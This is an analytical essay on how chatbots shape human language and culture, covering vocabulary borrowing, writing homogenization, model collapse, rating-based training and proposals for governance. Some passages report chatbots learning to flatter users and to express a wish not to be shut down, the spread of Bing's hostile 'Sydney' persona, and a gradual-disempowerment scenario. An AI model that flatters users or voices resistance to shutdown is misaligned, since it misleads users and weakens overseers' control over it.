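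After 12 rounds, participants spent three minutes on number and spatial puzzles. They then described new pictures aloud, without the chatbot, for someone they expected to play later. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time, its synonym 23% of the time, and neither in the remaining cases. When asked which of the two words they preferred, they chose the chatbot's word 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if it had no influence. Only 3% of participants had noticed the pattern.

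This is strong evidence that people can take a word from a chatbot without noticing and use it with someone else. When people used either word in their own descriptions, they used the chatbot's about 72% of the time, compared with 63% when they saw both words and chose between them. This may mean the chatbot mostly affected which word came to mind first, rather than which one people liked.

The experiment differs from ordinary chatbot use in two ways. The researchers chose familiar words of similar formality, so participants only had to switch between words they already used. That is a smaller step than taking up a rare, bookish word like "delve". Participants had also practised aloud for 12 rounds.

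The chatbot was also instructed never to adopt the participant's word. Real chatbots usually reply with "cup" to a user who says "cup", so the effect should be weaker outside the lab. *Accommodation Goes Both Ways* (2026), a study of conversations in eight languages, found that language models shift towards their users' vocabulary more strongly than users shift towards the models'.

### How far does the influence reach?

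The podcast study is larger than the experiment, but Yakura and colleagues overstate its result by calling it a shift across the population. They sampled only podcasts in English, and while their estimate for all categories together is 9%, the true figure could easily be zero. They found a shift among people who talk about science and technology on podcasts, who probably use chatbots more than most people do. Such groups matter because new words often start in one group and spread, but "delve" declined before it had clearly spread beyond this one.

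The word is also rare. At the rates Anderson and colleagues measured, and assuming people speak 150 words a minute, a listener would have heard it about once in 38 hours of talk before 2022 and once in 26 hours afterwards.

Almost no research has examined chatbots' influence on speech in languages other than English. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) covers many of them, but only in news writing, where journalists may have pasted the words from a chatbot.

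The claim that the change will last is even weaker. The 2025 version described machine-made traits as "measurably and irreversibly embedded" in human culture, based on 18 months of data. Two years later, the most famous of them had become less common. The experiment can't show whether the change lasts, because it measured what people remembered after three minutes. "Boast" and "meticulous" are better candidates for lasting change, perhaps because fewer people recognise them as chatbot words.

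Brinkmann is more careful, telling Scientific American that patterns stored in AI "seem to be transmitting back to the human mind". He suggested that this happens because people tend to copy those they regard as knowledgeable or important, and many may come to see AI that way. That describes the game players who chose the highest scorer, but it fits the speech evidence less well. Seeing a chatbot as knowledgeable doesn't explain why someone would copy its use of "mug", and hardly anyone in the experiment knew they were copying. Brinkmann's remark in *Role Reversals*, an article in Communications of the ACM, that people "unconsciously imitate and emulate others around them" fits that evidence better.

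If the process is ordinary imitation, AI may not be a special kind of influence. Yakura takes this view, but told Scientific American that "the speed and scale at which AI is being introduced is different". *Accommodation Goes Both Ways* supports the view that AI's influence is ordinary, since it found that people adapted their vocabulary to language models about as much as to other people. Older research had found that people treated bots differently, which the paper attributes to the incoherent answers of earlier systems. However, *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* cites research in which people adapted more to a partner they believed was a computer.

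Imitation matters more when people pick up words from a chatbot, because its favorite words reach millions of users at once, while a friend's affect only a few dozen people. But this influence may become harder to measure as models improve. James Evans, a sociologist at the University of Chicago who was not involved in the study, told Scientific American that counting words was the right method for the time, but that the differences would become harder to detect. GPT-5 already has far fewer verbal habits than its predecessors. Researchers may next have to look at sentence structure or the way people present ideas, where they have no marker as convenient as "delve".

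## What could machine culture do to human societies?

Borrowing a few words from chatbots does little harm. Chatbots would matter much more if they also shaped people's beliefs and values, and Brinkmann and colleagues described two opposite ways this could go wrong.

In one scenario, market power or regulation leaves the world with a handful of dominant models. Nearly everyone then learns from the same few sources, and political and economic powers compete to shape those sources. In the other, which the researchers call a "Tower of Babel", each person has a personalised model that confirms what they already think. People gradually lose a shared picture of the world and find it harder to talk to one another.

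The two dangers could occur together. A company could serve a billion people with one model that writes in the same style for everyone but agrees with each user about politics. Writing styles would converge while political beliefs diverged, so it makes little sense to ask whether culture as a whole is becoming more uniform.

### Are writing and ideas becoming more alike?

So far, the evidence for convergence is stronger. *Technohybridism* reviews several experiments, including one by Doshi and Hauser (2024) on story writing. Access to AI-generated ideas raised the creativity ratings of individual stories but made the stories more similar. Each writer benefits from the tool and has no reason to give it up, while the loss of variety shows only in the whole collection.

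Padmakumar and He (2024) likewise found that people who wrote with a model trained to follow instructions produced less varied content as a group. Agarwal and colleagues (2025) found that AI suggestions moved Indian participants' writing towards Western styles. Jakesch and colleagues (2023) found that writing with a model set up to favour one side of a debate shifted both people's arguments and the opinions they later reported.

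In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) give a reason to expect convergence. Developers train models to reproduce the patterns in the training data as accurately as possible on average, so the models handle common situations best and rare or new ones worst.

But most of these experiments lasted a single session or used a limited group of people. Participants who do the same task with the same tool are especially likely to converge. Outside the lab, people bring different questions to different models, and nobody has shown that the effects make culture as a whole less varied.

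Convergence isn't always a loss either, since a good solution should spread. *Mutual benefits of social learning and algorithmic mediation for cumulative culture* (Czaplicka, Baumann and Rahwan, 2025) uses a simulation to study how much help from algorithms is too much. Each of 100 simulated people had 1,000 units of effort. Inventing something took 10 units, copying a neighbour took 5, and following an algorithm's recommendation took 1. Inventions built on earlier ones, so a person needed something at level three before reaching level four. About half of all possible inventions were worthless. The algorithm had access to every invention made so far and recommended the best one at the person's next level.

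The more people relied on the algorithm, the higher the levels they reached. But their items were most valuable when they combined recommendations with copying from neighbours. The best mixture depended on how many neighbours they had. With an average of one neighbour each, people did best when they used the algorithm about 70% of the time. When they relied on it more than was best, they rarely invented anything, so the algorithm had fewer good items to recommend.

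The result depends partly on the simulation's rule that people try to invent only when they find nothing to copy. Under that rule, an all-knowing recommender that is easy to consult is bound to crowd out invention. Czaplicka and colleagues also left out biased algorithms and machines that invent things themselves, and they haven't tested the prediction on people. The three researchers also co-wrote the 2023 article, so their model makes a concern from that article more precise but doesn't independently support it. If machines also invented things, as that article predicts, relying on them more heavily might do less damage.

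### Model collapse and the human anchor

AI systems can lose variety too. Model collapse happens when developers train models on the output of earlier models, and rare things disappear first.

Suppose a model learns from 1,000 texts, and only one contains a certain dialect word. The model then writes 1,000 new texts, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing the word, and the next model learns only from those. The chance that none of them contains the word is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. If that happens, no later model can learn it. After ten rounds, the word has about an 84% chance of being gone, while a word that appeared in half of the original texts will still be about as common as before. In practice the loss can be faster, because models tend to favour what is already common, and each round of training strengthens that tendency.

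Developers can prevent this by keeping the human texts. *Technohybridism* cites Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), who found that models could avoid collapse when machine-written text was added to human text instead of replacing it. In the example, the dialect word survives because the original 1,000 texts stay in the collection.

Yakura and colleagues doubt that human language can still provide an independent correction for language models. If people pick up words from chatbots, even their unscripted speech carries some machine influence, and a developer who collects fresh human language to correct a model will also collect some of the model's own word choices.

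This is right in principle, but the measured influence is small. The researchers found a modest rise in the use of a few dozen words, some of which have since declined. They did not train language models to see whether such a shift does any harm. An anchor can also be useful despite some machine influence, as long as it supplies the rare forms that models lose. People who say "boast" a little more often can still supply plenty of those. Text from before ChatGPT also remains available, although it can't teach a model new slang. The anchor would fail if people stopped using rare forms, so the writing experiments are more worrying than the word counts.

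Brinkmann and colleagues suggest that human conformity may protect the differences between cultures. If people conform to those around them, each village becomes uniform but the villages stay different from one another. The researchers think machines could probably learn similar strategies without human help.

### One source with many listeners

A chatbot talks to far more people than any person can. To show why this matters, Yakura and colleagues simulated 2,000 speakers who each preferred one of two synonyms. About 10% started with the word that the AI would favour. Each speaker had about six neighbours. At each step, a randomly chosen speaker copied the preference of a random neighbour or, in 0.5% of cases, made a fresh choice, with a 10% chance of choosing the AI's word.

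The researchers then added a source that never changed its word and connected it to between 0.5% and 10% of the speakers. For comparison, they made one ordinary speaker always keep the same word. The well-connected source raised the use of its word much more than the ordinary speaker did, even among speakers with no direct link to it.

A rough calculation shows why, if we ignore the exact shape of the network. Any speaker's preference can be traced back from person to person until the trail ends at the source or at somebody's fresh choice. Let *h* be the chance of reaching the source at each step back, and *n* the chance of reaching a fresh choice, which is 0.005. Then:

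share using the source's word = (h + 0.1 × n) ÷ (h + n)

A source connected to 10% of speakers is one of about seven contacts for each of those speakers, so *h* is 0.10 ÷ 7, or about 0.014. The share eventually settles near 77%. For a stubborn speaker with six neighbours, *h* is 0.0005 and the share settles near 18%. The two are equally stubborn, and the difference comes from how many people listen to them.

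Real chatbots reach a larger share of people than the simulated source did, but their word choices are less fixed. They adapt to their users' words, and developers change the models, as happened with "delve". Real speakers can also decide that a word sounds like a chatbot and avoid it, which the simulated speakers couldn't do. The simulation therefore supports only the claim that a few widely used systems could have great influence if people don't resist it, and doesn't show how often people will resist.

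### What human ratings select for

People also shape the machines. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train chatbots, a model produces several answers, people choose the ones they prefer, and training makes similar answers more likely. Brinkmann and colleagues compare the model to a student who offers many solutions and the raters to teachers who pick the best. In their framework, this is cultural selection in which people decide which machine behaviour persists.

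Raters reward what they like, which may differ from what is true or good for them. A rater who can't tell which of two answers is correct may choose the friendlier one, or the one that matches their own opinion. If enough raters do this, the model learns to flatter. Brinkmann and colleagues cite research in which training on ratings made chatbots more likely to endorse strong political views and to express a wish not to be shut down, although the developers intended neither. But ratings aren't the only cause of flattery, since models trained only on human text also learned to repeat users' views.

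The researchers also suggest that people may favour machines that produce appealing falsehoods. Some false stories are easy to believe because they fit people's intuitions about nature or their religious practices, and a machine that produces such stories may please more users than one that corrects the falsehoods. This is plausible, but it is a conjecture, unlike the findings on flattery.

Human feedback could contribute to both dangers. If a small group of raters shapes a model that everyone uses, their tastes spread to all its users. If the model learns from raters to agree with whoever is using it, it will tell different users different things. Developers can't solve both problems just by collecting more ratings.

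### Who should decide what the models value?

Brinkmann and colleagues propose that researchers first learn to measure how diverse each model is, and how diverse all the models in use are together. Both measurements matter because a hundred models could each sound balanced and still give nearly identical answers. Researchers would also have to work out how much diversity is healthy. Brinkmann and colleagues set no target beyond a level that lets communities keep control of their own culture and still cooperate.

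Communities would then decide together which knowledge and values go into the models they use. People within a community disagree, so the researchers point to experimental ways of combining their views, such as voting on different algorithms or having a language model draft statements that people with opposing opinions can accept. Developers could put the chosen values into a model by selecting its training data, collecting human ratings or giving it written rules. Someone would have to check that the model reflects these values, and the researchers say good methods for this are lacking.

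Finally, they want long-term monitoring, which they call "society-in-the-loop" control. A person supervising one machine can catch its mistakes, but slow changes across a whole culture would need public oversight.

These are sensible aims, but the article doesn't explain who counts as a community or what would make a company obey its decision. A language model that drafts a consensus also influences it, so the public would need some way to check the drafts. There has been little progress towards public control. According to Constantin's *Stanford AI100 report* (2026), the latest report from Stanford's hundred-year study of AI found that the public has had little say. In the Max Planck Society's *AI has become a major force shaping our world*, Rahwan, who sat on the study's panel, discusses the growing concentration of AI power.

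### Could competition between organisations protect people?

In their 2023 article, Brinkmann and colleagues describe AI that surpasses humans in general as a possible existential threat, but note that experts disagree about how great the risk is and when it might arise. They observe that cultural evolution also works on groups. Companies, universities, cities and states compete, and the practices of successful ones spread. In future these organisations may include superhuman AI. The article's boldest suggestion is that "engineering this evolutionary process" could help to ensure human survival and agency.

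The article doesn't say who would do the engineering. Competition by itself rewards whatever helps an organisation win. Suppose one company has people check every important decision and its rival lets an AI decide at once. If the rival makes better decisions faster, it will grow and others will copy it. To keep people in charge, a government would have to require human checks at both companies. But governments compete too, and one that imposes costly rules may fear falling behind the others.

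Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) develop this objection at length in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They expect companies that insist on close human oversight to lose to those that don't. This competition may then leave governments less able or willing to correct the problem, because the winning companies can use their wealth to influence politics, and a state funded by taxes on AI profits depends less on its citizens.

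Kulveit and colleagues also view culture in evolutionary terms and cite the 2023 article. They argue that harmful ideas could always spread only so far because they needed people to carry them. An ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear when their community lost to rival communities. If AI systems can create and spread ideas among themselves, an idea may flourish even if it harms people. Culture could come to favour what AI systems easily understand and pass on, or what benefits them.

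The disagreement therefore depends on whether successful organisations will still need people. If they do, competition between groups gives people some protection, as Brinkmann and colleagues hope. An organisation that runs well without human workers, customers or taxpayers has much less reason to look after them.

Kulveit and colleagues give little direct evidence for the cultural part of their argument. Their main example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and these texts entered the training data of later models. Other companies' models could then take on the same personality after a few lines of prompting. This shows that a trait can pass from machine to machine through human culture. But human selection still played a role. Sydney spread because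 people found it fascinating, and companies now usually adjust their models to suppress it.

They also fear that AI will speed up cultural change so much that people have no time to develop "cultural antibodies", meaning habits that protect them from harmful ideas. The decline of "delve" gives some reason for hope, although a persuasive falsehood is much harder to notice than an annoying word. Podcast speakers began using "delve" less after about mid-2024, perhaps partly because they had come to associate it with chatbots.

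### Tools or participants?

Farrell and colleagues think that talk of superhuman agents distracts from the real issues. They compare large models to writing and print, which let people use what others know, and to markets and bureaucracies, which also reorganise that knowledge. A price sums up many facts about supply and demand without anyone having to know them all. Similarly, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application draws on thousands of earlier applicants and the people who rated the model's answers.

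This account agrees with much of the 2023 article. Farrell and colleagues also ask whether large models will make culture more uniform or more divided, and they point out that people asked the same about markets. The sociologist Max Weber feared that markets and bureaucracy would make life drearily uniform, while John Stuart Mill thought trade would bring people into contact with other ways of living. Farrell and colleagues suggest preserving variety by letting models with different perspectives debate one another.

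They also draw on history for a more practical answer to who should steer. Print led to editors, peer review and libel law, and markets led to deposit insurance and financial regulators. People had to fight for these institutions, which worked only partly and needed constant revision. This answer is more concrete than engineering the evolution of organisations, but it assumes that people will keep enough power to build such institutions, which Kulveit and colleagues doubt.

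Farrell and colleagues disagree with Brinkmann and colleagues about whether machines participate in culture. In March 2025, Farrell and colleagues wrote that large models are fundamentally different from intelligent agents and that making them bigger wouldn't change this. That claim has become harder to defend now that language models carry out long tasks and make new discoveries. In *AI as Social Technology* (2026), Farrell and Shalizi still call it a "category error" to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making. A model can make a discovery because someone asked it to, so new discoveries alone don't refute their view.

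The two views are also less opposed than they sound. A company is a social technology in this sense even though it consists of people with their own goals. James Evans co-wrote both the 2025 article and *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture*, which cites the two accounts together to support treating AI as a distinct technology with its own dynamics. Regulators can learn from the history of print and markets whether or not models are agents, but that history offers little guidance on AI systems that act without being asked.

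### The measurement problem

The main objection to all these accounts is that nobody can yet say how much of a cultural change is due to machines. Brinkmann and colleagues call this an open "grand challenge". People have always used tools to make and share culture, so there is no culture made without them to compare with.

The cause of filter bubbles is easy to misjudge. Researchers first blamed algorithms and only later gave more weight to users' own choices. If someone watches ten videos from one political side and a website then recommends fifty more, the recommendations may have narrowed that person's views, or the person may have been looking for such videos anyway and would have found them through a search. The causes are even harder to separate with chatbots, because the user chooses the question, the chatbot adapts its answer to the user, and the user decides which parts to keep.

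Experiments can separate them on a small scale. When researchers randomly assign which word a chatbot uses, or which groups learn from machines, they know what caused the difference. But they can't give one country a single dominant model and another many, then wait thirty years. The best substitute may be to compare places or schools that adopt the same tool at different times, though late adopters will still read what early adopters write.

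*Technohybridism* divides the problem into what machines produce, what people select, what they take up and what lasts. If a chatbot suggests a phrase a million times but editors always delete it, the phrase has hardly changed the language. Most of the writing experiments measured what people wrote with the tool's help, and few could show what effects remained afterwards.

A researcher who uses a language model to study public opinion may be analysing posts that similar models helped to write. According to *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture*, AI can describe a culture more precisely than ever but predicts its future less well, because the same technology is changing it. The paper compares this problem to the uncertainty principle in physics. The comparison is too strong, because the physical limit follows from the laws of quantum mechanics, while better records of which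 texts involved AI could ease the problem in culture.

The objection does little to weaken the finding that AI help makes stories more alike, because that finding comes from an experiment. It is much more serious for the claim that culture is starting to favour what suits machines. It also affects the proposed remedies, because a society that monitored its culture and saw diversity fall would still have to find out whether AI was the cause before it could know whether changing the models would help.
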